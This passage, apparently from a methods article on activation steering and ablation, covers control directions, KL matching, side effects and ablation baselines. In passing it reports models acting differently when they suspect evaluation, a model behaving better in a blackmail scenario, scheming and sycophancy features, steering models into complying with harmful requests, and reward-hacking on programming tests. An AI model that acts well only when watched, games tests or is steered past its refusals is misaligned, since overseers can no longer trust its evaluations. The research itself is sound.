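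In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the formula for steering just before the output layer. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend it to earlier layers, where most steering takes place, by including how the later layers transform the push. They find that sensitivity at these earlier layers differs greatly between directions.

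Suppose $v^\top F v$ is 0.2 for the feature and 0.05 for a control direction. Suppose also that each unit of strength changes the behaviour by 10 percentage points along the feature and 5 along the control.

| | Feature | Control |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at strength 1 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Strength needed for a KL divergence of 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Change in behaviour at strength 1 | 10 points | 5 points |
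| Change in behaviour at a KL divergence of 0.10 | 10 points | 10 points |

At equal strength, the feature looks twice as effective as the control because it disturbs the model four times as much. The feature has no advantage when the two are matched on KL divergence.

The formula holds only for small pushes. The earlier shift from 90% "True" to 70% had a KL divergence of 0.12, but the formula gives 0.08. Testers try different strengths until the measured divergence reaches the target. They measure it on neutral text, so that the intended change in behaviour doesn't count as damage, and they must not look at the behaviour while adjusting the strength. The match applies only to that kind of text and that number of generated tokens. It also matches the directions at only one point on each dose-response curve, so a full comparison would repeat the matching at several KL values.

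### A test with 960 control directions

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) applied these ideas to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 along a mean-difference direction meant to reduce sycophancy, and measured how far the logits moved towards the non-sycophantic answer on 128 test items. They compared this direction with 320 controls from each of three families. Steering along each direction, including the feature, produced a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. Luo and colleagues fixed the tests and thresholds in advance.

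The feature moved the score by 4.23 on average.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls exceeding 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The threshold was 0.01, so the average effect passed against the random and subspace directions but not against the shuffled ones.

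The random directions moved the score by 1.12 on average, about 26% of the feature's effect, so a comparison with the unsteered model alone would overstate the effect specific to the feature. But the feature's effect is not just a general disturbance, since reversing the feature's direction lowered the score by 3.90.

Luo and colleagues then grouped all 960 controls by their cosine with the feature:

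| Average cosine | −0.88 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.00 (the feature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | −3.40 | 1.23 | 2.31 | 3.07 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 4.23 |

Directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.30 to the feature had 73% of its effect. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a broad range of directions around the feature causes the behaviour than that the feature's exact direction does. The groups mix control families that differ in other ways, and the results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

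Matching by KL divergence may explain part of this pattern. Suppose $v^\top F v$ is 0.2 along the feature and 0.01 along everything perpendicular to it, with no interaction between the two. A direction with a cosine of 0.30 to the feature then has a sensitivity of 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.91 × 0.01 = 0.027. To reach the same KL divergence as a push along the feature, a push in this direction must be 2.7 times as long, so it moves the state 0.30 × 2.7 = 0.81 times as far along the feature. A push of equal length would move it only 0.30 times as far. Both comparisons are therefore worth reporting, because matching by length can put the controls at a disadvantage and matching by KL can give partly aligned controls much longer pushes.

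### Why shuffled directions can resemble the feature

Shuffling the labels should remove the concept, but a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the feature. The four that outperformed the feature were largely copies of it, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80.

Suppose, for example, that the difference within each pair has a component of 3 along the feature and a component of 4 in another direction that varies randomly from pair to pair. With 100 pairs and correct labels, the average difference is 3 along the feature and about 4/√100 = 0.4 elsewhere. With randomly shuffled labels, the components along the feature partly cancel, and their average is typically 0.3 or −0.3. The rest still averages about 0.4, so the shuffled direction has a length of about 0.5. Once rescaled to length 1, it typically has a cosine of 0.6 or −0.6 with the feature.

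Collecting more pairs doesn't lower the typical cosine, because both parts shrink at the same rate. With 10,000 pairs they would be 0.03 and 0.04, and the typical cosine would still be 0.6. Luo and colleagues predict the spread of the cosines by dividing the typical component along the mean direction by the typical length of a pair's difference. For their sycophancy data this gives 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. The simulated spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models.

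Despite this resemblance, the test still has the right error rate if the two members of each pair are interchangeable when the concept has no effect. But it has less power to distinguish the feature from directions that contain much of it, so a tester should publish the cosines next to the p-value. They can be computed without running the model again. Another remedy is to swap the labels in exactly half of the pairs. This would cancel the shared component completely in the toy example, but only partly in real data, where the component varies between pairs.

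### What a failed test leaves open

The plan also included a worst-case test. Luo and colleagues took the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile, and compared it with the same figure for the controls. The feature's value was −1.50, so steering moved at least seven items by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. The adjusted p-values were between 0.79 and 0.97, so the feature failed the test against all three control families. The overall verdict was negative because it required a pass on both tests against every family.

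This doesn't prove that the feature has no specific effect. The verdict requires six passes, and if each test had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the tests were independent, all six would pass only 26% of the time. Luo and colleagues don't know how often their worst-case test would detect a real effect. They did calibrate the test of the average, using artificial directions with a known cosine to the direction in which the behaviour changes fastest. With 100 controls per family and a looser threshold, that test detected a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15. The feature's cosine was 0.154, near the limit of what the test could detect.

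They also tested whether any direction could meet all the requirements, using 512 items and 999 controls per family. A direction that made the model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The requirements can therefore be met, but switching to French is a conspicuous change, and these passes don't show that 128 items are enough to detect a subtler one. None of the three passes held up under a conservative check that allowed slight departures from the assumption that the members of a pair are interchangeable.

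Passing the comparison with control directions would not have shown what the feature represents either. In the examples used to build the sycophancy direction, the desired answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". Luo and colleagues therefore tested 64 facts with two kinds of user, one who had the fact wrong and one who had it right, in two models with two scoring methods each. Steering raised the score for correcting the mistaken user in all four cases. In three of them it also lowered the score for agreeing with the user who was right, so the direction may have made the models more likely to contradict people in general. None of the control families can reveal this problem, because shuffling the labels removes the direction's association with "No" along with its association with not being sycophantic. Detecting it requires test prompts where the answer that isn't sycophantic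 doesn't begin with "No".

### When a random direction changes the outcome

Steering along a random direction can also shift the baseline enough to change how a result looks. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction while it wrote stories, and measured the average share of these social events in 100 stories per condition. As a control, they steered along one random direction of equal length, perpendicular to the probe's. The table shows how much the share changed relative to no steering, in percentage points. Steering strengths are in standard deviations of the feature's value.

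| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

Whether the probe's direction seems better at adding or removing social events depends on the baseline. It seems better at removing them when compared with no steering, but better at adding them when compared with the random direction. At strength 16, the differences from the random direction are +23.7 points for adding and −17.8 points for removing. The direction works as intended in both comparisons, so both support it.

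Jung and colleagues tried only one random direction, so the drop of 6.6 to 7.8 points may not be typical of random pushes. That direction may happen to be connected with social events. Pushing the opposite way would help distinguish such a connection from general disruption, since the connection should then raise the share, while disruption should lower it again. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, disruption occurred at strength 8, where pushes both towards and away from social events lowered the share, by 12 and 14 points, and most of the stories degenerated.

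### How many control directions a test needs

If the feature is no different from its controls, it is equally likely to have any rank among them. With $B$ controls, of which $k$ have an effect at least as large as the feature's, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With $B$ control directions, the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, even if the feature beats every control. Testing several families, layers or features requires more controls, because a standard correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests.

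| Significance level | Number of tests | Controls needed per test, if none beats the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 299 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 399 |

Luo and colleagues started with 100 controls per family and realised that their smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or 0.03, so nothing could have passed at 0.01. With 320 controls, the minimum is 3/321, or 0.009. The shuffled family had four exceedances and a p-value of 5/321. Two exceedances would have brought it below the threshold, so the average effect would have passed without two of the directions that closely resembled the feature.

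The same problem can arise with any test based on random draws. In one secondary analysis of their probes, Jung and colleagues made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 random resamples each. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but the strictest threshold was 0.00004, so no comparison could have been significant, however large the effect. They noticed this and described the results without claiming significance.

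Even a few controls are useful for estimating the average effect of steering in a random direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and shows that its main averages barely depend on which of the five it subtracts. But ranking the feature against five controls can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. Adding controls also can't make up for having too few prompts, because it doesn't reduce the noise in the feature's measured effect.

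### Why the layer needs separate data

Picking the feature's best layer out of 20 makes the comparison with controls unfair, because the feature gets more chances to succeed than they do. At any one layer, a useless direction beats all 99 controls by luck 1% of the time. If the layers are independent, the chance that this happens at one or more of the 20 is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%. The tester therefore can't confirm the effect with the same data used to pick the layer.

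Testing the chosen layer on new prompts, as suggested earlier, removes the luck that came from the old prompts but not the luck in the direction itself. Random directions differ in their real effects, so a direction unrelated to the concept may work well at one of 20 layers, and it will keep working there on new prompts. One solution is to choose the layer without looking at steered behaviour, as Luo and colleagues did in their positive controls by picking the layer at which the pairs used to build the direction agreed best with each other. The other is to run every control at all 20 layers and compare its best result with the feature's best result, which takes 20 times as many runs.

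Choosing a model raises the same issue. Jung and colleagues picked OLMo over Gemma after the pilot showed that steering worked in both directions in OLMo. The main experiment's 100 random seeds included the 30 from that pilot, so the main experiment was not an independent replication, as they acknowledge.

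## Measuring what else the intervention changes

If steering makes a model lie less often, it may have made the model more honest, but it may also have made it worse at inventing lies, more likely to give the answer the tester seems to want, or too incoherent to make any clear claim. A larger effect than control directions produce, even ones matched by KL divergence, doesn't rule out these side effects, because the feature's direction may itself cause them. Side effects therefore matter for the causal claim as well as for whether the steering is useful.

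### When shorter or broken answers look honest

Suppose a judge marks an answer as deceptive if it contains at least one misleading sentence. The unsteered model writes ten sentences per answer, and each has an independent 5% chance of being misleading, so $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, of its answers count as deceptive. Steering shortens the answers to four sentences but leaves the 5% unchanged, and the deception score falls to 19%. If steering also turns one answer in ten into gibberish, which the judge marks as not deceptive, the score falls to 17%, less than half its original value, although the model's intelligible sentences are as likely to be misleading as before. The tester could detect this by counting misleading sentences as a share of all intelligible sentences, or by asking the unsteered model to answer in four sentences.

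Steering often changes how much a model elaborates. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. A single pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or terser, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so correcting for length would not remove the whole pattern.

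Incoherent answers can reduce a score to zero. In the sweep by Cao and colleagues, the share of harmful answers fell from 37% to 0% at high strengths, by which point only 4 of 313 answers were still coherent enough to count.

Damage can also make a model look resistant to steering. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report when someone was steering them, then steered both the trained and the original models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The trained version of Qwen 2.5 32B gave the intended wrong answer 35% of the time and the original 21%. Part of the difference arose because strong steering made the original give incoherent answers, which can't be the intended wrong one. At the highest strength, 55% of its answers were incoherent.

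Agreeableness is harder to spot because the text stays fluent. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and measured how often the model showed awareness of being evaluated. Features related to sycophancy raised this awareness about as much as features related to scheming did. A tester who steered only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming caused the increase, even though a general readiness to meet the researcher's expectations could have the same effect.

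A side effect doesn't refute the causal claim by itself. For example, an honest answer may be shorter because it leaves out an invented excuse. But the side effect gives the tester a specific rival explanation to check.

### Why pushing one direction moves others

A push of size $\alpha$ along the direction $d$ changes the value of another feature $f$ by $\alpha\,(d \cdot f)$, so it leaves $f$ alone only if the two directions are perpendicular. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into a measure. If steering changes the state from $h$ to $x$, the collateral damage is the expected squared change along the non-target directions:

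$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f \cdot (x - h))^2\big] = (x - h)^\top \Sigma_f\, (x - h), \qquad \Sigma_f = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top]$$

The average runs over all features other than the target. Squaring the changes stops increases and decreases from cancelling.

For example, let the target be $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and suppose the model has three other features: (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0, 1). A push of 1 along $d$ raises the target's value by 1 and changes the other features' values by 0.8, 0.64 and 0, so the collateral damage is (0.64 + 0.41 + 0)/3 = 0.35. A longer push of 1.67 along the first entry alone also raises the target's value by 1, but it doesn't change the other three features, so its collateral damage is 0.

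Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace $\Sigma_f$ with the average of $h h^\top$ over ordinary text. A change of a given size then counts as more damaging if it lies along directions in which hidden states usually have large values. Like the covariance matrix behind a probe, this average describes the states that reach a layer but not how later layers respond to them. In Qwen2.5-14B, the measured damage still correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. However, the comparison varied the steering strength, and stronger steering tends to raise the measured damage and lower accuracy, so the size of the change alone might have predicted accuracy almost as well.

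Their remedy, COAST, keeps the state's length fixed and sets its cosine with the target direction. It then searches for the state that meets both conditions with the least collateral damage. They tested it by steering four models to comply with harmful requests. At equal success rates, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition did. But a simple rotation towards the target, which also preserves length, did nearly as well, with average accuracy within 0.4 points of COAST's in every model and a success rate within about 2 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from preserving length, and little from the weighting.

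Cosines between directions predict side effects too poorly to replace measuring them. The formula $\alpha\,(d \cdot f)$ is exact at the layer where the tester pushes, but later layers transform the push before it affects behaviour. Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, at doses low enough to keep the text from degenerating. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The best of several similarity measures explained only 23% of the variation in these side effects.

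One reason is that the cosine between two directions is symmetric, while the effects of steering along them often are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. Raj compared cosines with effects in 1,176 combinations of behaviours, layers and models and found a correlation of 0.29, which fell to 0.04 when the signs were ignored. The cosine therefore weakly predicted which way a behaviour would move and barely predicted how far. A direction with a low cosine to refusal can still change refusal, so the tester has to measure the effect.

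### How far steering can go within a set loss

Raj asked how much of a behaviour steering can change if the tester limits the loss of other abilities. The study used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, survival instinct, preferring immediate rewards, and coordinating with other AI systems. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases. The procedure had four steps:

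1. Compute the mean difference at every layer from pairs of opposite answers.
2. Choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most on a separate set of questions, without looking at other abilities.
3. At that layer, measure accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (plausible continuations of a text). Keep a dose only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss greater than the limit on all three, then choose the dose with the largest effect on the behaviour. If no dose is both useful and within the limit, choose zero.
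4. Freeze the layer and dose, and test the behaviour and the benchmarks on new questions.

A case survived if the behaviour still changed significantly and all three benchmarks stayed within the limit.

| Limit on loss | Cases with a nonzero dose | Cases that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The effects on behaviour averaged 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. At the strictest limit, most failures were on the benchmarks. Of the 24 cases, 23 kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within 1 point on the benchmarks.

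This doesn't show that the other 15 cases lost more than a point. Suppose steering does no net harm but flips 4% of the answers on a benchmark, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 1,500 questions, the change in accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.04/1500}$, or 0.5 points, and the interval reaches about 1 point below the measured change. A harmless dose would then fail the 1-point limit about half the time on that benchmark alone. Raj acknowledges that uncertainty of this kind may explain some of the failures.

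Raj also compared the 109 distinct nonzero settings with three families of control directions, using 20 directions from each family per setting. The controls changed the behaviour by close to zero on average, but this is weak evidence because controls that raise a behaviour cancel those that lower it. A stricter comparison uses the 97.5th percentile of each set of 20, which is close to the largest effect in the set. The learned direction exceeded it in 96% of settings for random directions of equal length, 84% for random directions matched by KL divergence and 72% for shuffled labels. The lower figure for shuffled labels is expected, because shuffled-label directions often resemble the feature.

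The limits protected only the three benchmarks used to set them. At the doses chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token, went up by 6.63%. The protected benchmarks were all multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, which may be why the damage didn't show up on the protected benchmarks. Only 14 of the 56 cases had a statistically clear loss on GSM8K, but Raj used 64 questions, so each was worth 1.6 points and the test could easily miss a moderate loss in a single case.

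A judge also scored free-form answers to 24 prompts per behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering but about 2.08 in both steered conditions, which looks more like disruption than control. Llama 3.1 also failed to finish 7 of 24 answers within 4,096 tokens when steered away from refusal, and 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before judging, so the failures appear only in a separate count and not in the behaviour scores.

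### What a small average loss can hide

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 50 need multi-step arithmetic. Steering lowers accuracy on those 50 from 80% to 40% and changes nothing else. The model loses 20 correct answers, so the average falls by 2 points and stays within a 3-point limit. Gains can also hide losses, since the average falls by the same 2 points if 100 right answers become wrong and 80 wrong answers become right.

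The hidden loss matters most when the behaviour depends on the damaged skill. A model that can no longer work out how to exploit a test case will cheat less on programming tasks, even if the steered direction is unrelated to cheating. Testers should therefore count both the answers that change from right to wrong and those that change from wrong to right, and report the results by type of question.

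Averages over several benchmarks have the same weakness. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. One strong steering method had an average loss of 0.12 over eleven measures, each rescaled to a common range. That average could come from a loss of 0.12 on every measure, or from 0.66 on two and none on the other nine. No method that steers hidden states expressed the target concepts more than a prompt did without also having a higher average loss.

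The choice of test prompts can also hide damage. Yang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with mean differences and scored its answers from 0 to 2. The concept score rose by 0.31 both in English and, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58, so testing only in English would have underestimated the damage in the other languages by more than half.

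Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gains, so these directions probably overlap with the abilities they improved.

### When a narrow direction has broad effects

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They then averaged the difference between the hidden states of the fine-tuned and original models on the same prompts and added it to the original model. The share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0% to 23% on one benchmark and to 35% on another. Harmful answers appeared in all 16 categories the benchmarks covered, including disinformation and financial advice. Directions from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also made harmful answers more common, but directions from secure code had no comparable effect.

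A tester who measured only code security might have seen a clean dose-response curve and called the direction an "insecure code" feature, a label that omits most of the direction's effects.

Cao and colleagues describe the spread as emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. But both of their main benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the model refusing less in general could explain much of the result. Open-ended questions without harmful requests would help separate the two explanations.

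### When the model notices the push

A model may also react to the intervention itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether Claude models can notice changes to their hidden states. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought", added the direction for a word such as "bread" in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported nothing in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the result. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed.

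A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, as the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail scenario. If noticing the steering made a model suspect a test, its deception could fall for a reason unrelated to the feature.

Later studies disagree about how often models notice an intervention. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no sign of noticing in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. The models' answers distinguished altered from unaltered runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007), although probes on the hidden states of two of the models distinguished them with 75% and 96% accuracy. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength, with no false positives. The difference may reflect model size, the prompts or the kind of intervention.

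A model's denial is weak evidence that it noticed nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported 0.3% of injections by default. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

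Models also often detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines whether such detection is self-knowledge or just sensitivity to irregularities. A tester doesn't need to settle this question, because either could change the behaviour under test.

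Detection also depended on dose in a Gemma 2 9B model that Rivera and Africa had trained to notice steering. It was near zero at strengths below 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2. If an untrained model had a similar threshold, its behaviour could change abruptly partway through a sweep, and the tester might mistake this for the feature's own dose-response curve. This effect has not been demonstrated so far, because these studies mostly measured what models report. Rivera and Africa did test whether noticing steering helps a model resist it, and their trained models were easier to steer than the originals.

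Random directions are a poor control for the model detecting the intervention. Claude Opus 4.1 detected only 9 of 100 random directions, even at four times the strength that worked well for concept directions. Directions for unrelated concepts, such as "bread" in a test of deception, are a better control because the model should detect them about as often as it detects the feature's direction.

### What to report at every dose

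The following measurements are a reasonable minimum for every dose, including zero. The control directions need them too.

| Measurement | Rival explanation it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of answers that are incoherent or never finish | The behaviour disappeared because the text broke down |
| Average answer length, and the behaviour's rate per sentence | Shorter answers gave it fewer chances to appear |
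| Relevance of answers to the question | The model stopped doing the task |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test and on a test with written reasoning, with changes in each direction counted by type of question | The model lost an ability that the behaviour needs |
| Agreement with users who are right and with users who are wrong | The model became more agreeable or more contrary |
| Refusal of harmless and of harmful requests | The model became more or less willing to answer anything |
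| Scores on several other behaviours, chosen before the sweep | The direction controls something broader than its label |
| KL divergence on neutral text | The push disturbed the model in general |
| Remarks about tests or injected thoughts, and answers to a direct question about them in separate runs | The model reacted to the push itself |

Running every test in full at every dose can take a lot of computing time. Yang and colleagues ran their less compute-intensive tests on all 500 concepts and the others on a fixed subset of 50. A tester can save computing time in the same way by using a fixed subset of questions at every dose, which also shows which answers changed. The subset must still be large enough to support the claim. In the example where 4% of answers flip, a tester can measure a change to within about 1 percentage point with 1,500 questions, but only to within about 5 with 64.

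## Removing the feature or scaling its own activation

Testers remove the feature or scale down its activation, then measure how much of the behaviour remains. This checks whether the model needs the feature to produce the behaviour, which a steering sweep doesn't show.

### What replaces the feature

A hidden state has no blanks, so removing a value means putting another number in its place. If $a = d \cdot h$ is the feature's value and $v$ is the replacement, the new state is

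$$h' = h + (v - a)\,d$$

The main methods differ only in $v$. The last column uses the earlier toy example, in which the truth feature averages 2.6 on true statements and 0.6 on false ones.

| Method | Replacement $v$ | In the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The feature's average over a reference set | 1.6, if half the statements are true |
| Resampling ablation | The feature's value on a randomly drawn input | About 2.6 or about 0.6 |

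Setting $v = 0$ in the formula projects the direction out of the state. For an SAE feature, testers usually subtract the feature's own contribution instead, $h' = h - f d$, where $f$ is its activation. The two operations give different results when features overlap. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0) and activation 2, and another has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5, so the state is (5, 4). Subtracting the first feature's contribution leaves (3, 4). Projecting out its direction leaves (0, 4), because this also removes the 3 units that the second feature contributed along that direction.

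Zero sounds neutral but often isn't. In the toy example, it lies below the average for false statements, so zero ablation makes a true statement look more false than most false ones. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale to show this. They pair each statement with a partner that differs only in being true or false. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two feature values and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the statement's own, then the replacement $v$ corresponds to a dose of

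$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the statement its partner's value. In the toy example, zero ablation is equivalent to a dose of −1.6 for the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +1.6 for the false one, which strengthens it.

Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but not for every pair. If a true statement has a value of 2.1 and its partner 1.7, the midpoint is 1.9, and replacing the true statement's value with a mean of 1.6 gives a dose of −1.5. Resampling keeps the value realistic, but about half the draws come from statements of the same kind and leave the signal largely in place, so a tester needs to average over many draws. Zero is a more natural choice for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens.

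### Scaling as a dose

A tester can also scale the feature by a series of factors $s$, which gives doses anchored to the value that the model computed:

| Factor $s$ | Natural value 0 | Natural value 0.4 | Natural value 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

Scaling a feature's activation $a$ by a factor $s$ changes it by $(s - 1)a$, so the effect should be largest on inputs where the feature is most active. This prediction doesn't apply to additive steering. Scaling does nothing on inputs where the feature is inactive, so it can't show whether activating the feature there would trigger the behaviour.

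Factors between 0 and 1 usually keep the value within its natural range, but a factor of 5 may not, so the tester should compare the new values with natural ones, as in a steering sweep. Scaling also assumes that 0 means "absent". If false statements average 0.6 and true ones 2.6, doubling both raises the false ones to 1.2, which makes them look more true. Doubling each value's distance from the mean of 1.6 instead gives −0.4 and 3.6, which strengthens the distinction by moving the false statements down and the true ones up.

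Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, scaled the activations of 14 SAE features by 2 and 5 in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. All 14 were more active in mature cells than in immature ones, but when Kendiukhov amplified them fivefold in immature cells, nine moved most cells' outputs away from maturity. The three features in the latest layer tested moved every cell's output towards maturity. The shifts were tiny, about 0.001 to 0.003 in cosine similarity, but they show that a feature's correlation with an outcome may not predict even the direction of its effect.

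### Removing truth features from Gemma

Tiwari and colleagues compared removing a whole truth direction with removing a few SAE features related to it. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers to questions about factual statements, and intervened at layer 20 on the last token before the answer. Their probe separated true from false statements there with an AUROC of 0.98.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features in two ways. The probe ranking used $|w \cdot d_i|$, the alignment between the probe's weights and the feature's direction. The behaviour ranking used the average size of $\partial M / \partial f_i$, where $M$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" and $f_i$ is the feature's activation. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer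 flipped.

| Removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The size of the change doesn't explain which removal flipped more answers. The 16 most aligned features made up 13.9% of the state's length and the 16 shared ones 5.7%, yet removing the shared ones flipped more. The gap narrowed on held-out statements, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing an equal number of features high only in the probe ranking flipped 8.5%.

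To a first approximation, removing a feature changes the margin by

$$\Delta M \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}$$

so a feature matters only if it is active and the output is sensitive to it. Neither ranking takes account of activation. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by how much they actually contributed to the probe's score, which combines alignment with activation, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The 16 features with the steepest gradients flipped only 5.4%.

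The same formula suggests that the random features were a weak control. Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so removing 16 at random has almost no effect, and the KL divergence was near zero. Features with activations similar to those of the features being tested would have been a stronger control.

To check that the model stayed coherent, Tiwari and colleagues measured how often it still answered "True" or "False", which it did every time. A model guessing between the two words would also have passed. But as they removed more shared features, the margin between "True" and "False" stayed at 1.7 to 2.8 logits on average, so the model wasn't close to evenly split.

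Removing more features didn't always produce more flips. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lower-ranked features pushed the margin the other way. The number of features removed is therefore a poor measure of dose.

In one test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this as evidence that the features support the answer "True". The imbalance is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. The removal flipped 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" answers, which still favours their reading, but less strongly. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not make the model honest.

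### Removing one ability and sparing the rest

If removing a feature damages everything the model does, losing the target behaviour is weak evidence that the feature causes that behaviour. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) therefore measured how removal affected neighbouring abilities. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B sorted photographs into happiness, sadness, fear and neutral classes. Zhou selected 256 neurons that responded differently to fear images and multiplied their activations by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.

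With the feature's activation scaled to 0, the model's accuracy on fear images fell by 12.9 percentage points, while its average accuracy on the other three classes fell by 0.5 points. Zhou divides the first drop by the second to get a specificity index of 27. Each class had only 70 test images, so the drops correspond to 9 fear images and 1 of the 210 others. One more error among the others would have halved the index, so the 9 lost fear images are better evidence than the ratio.

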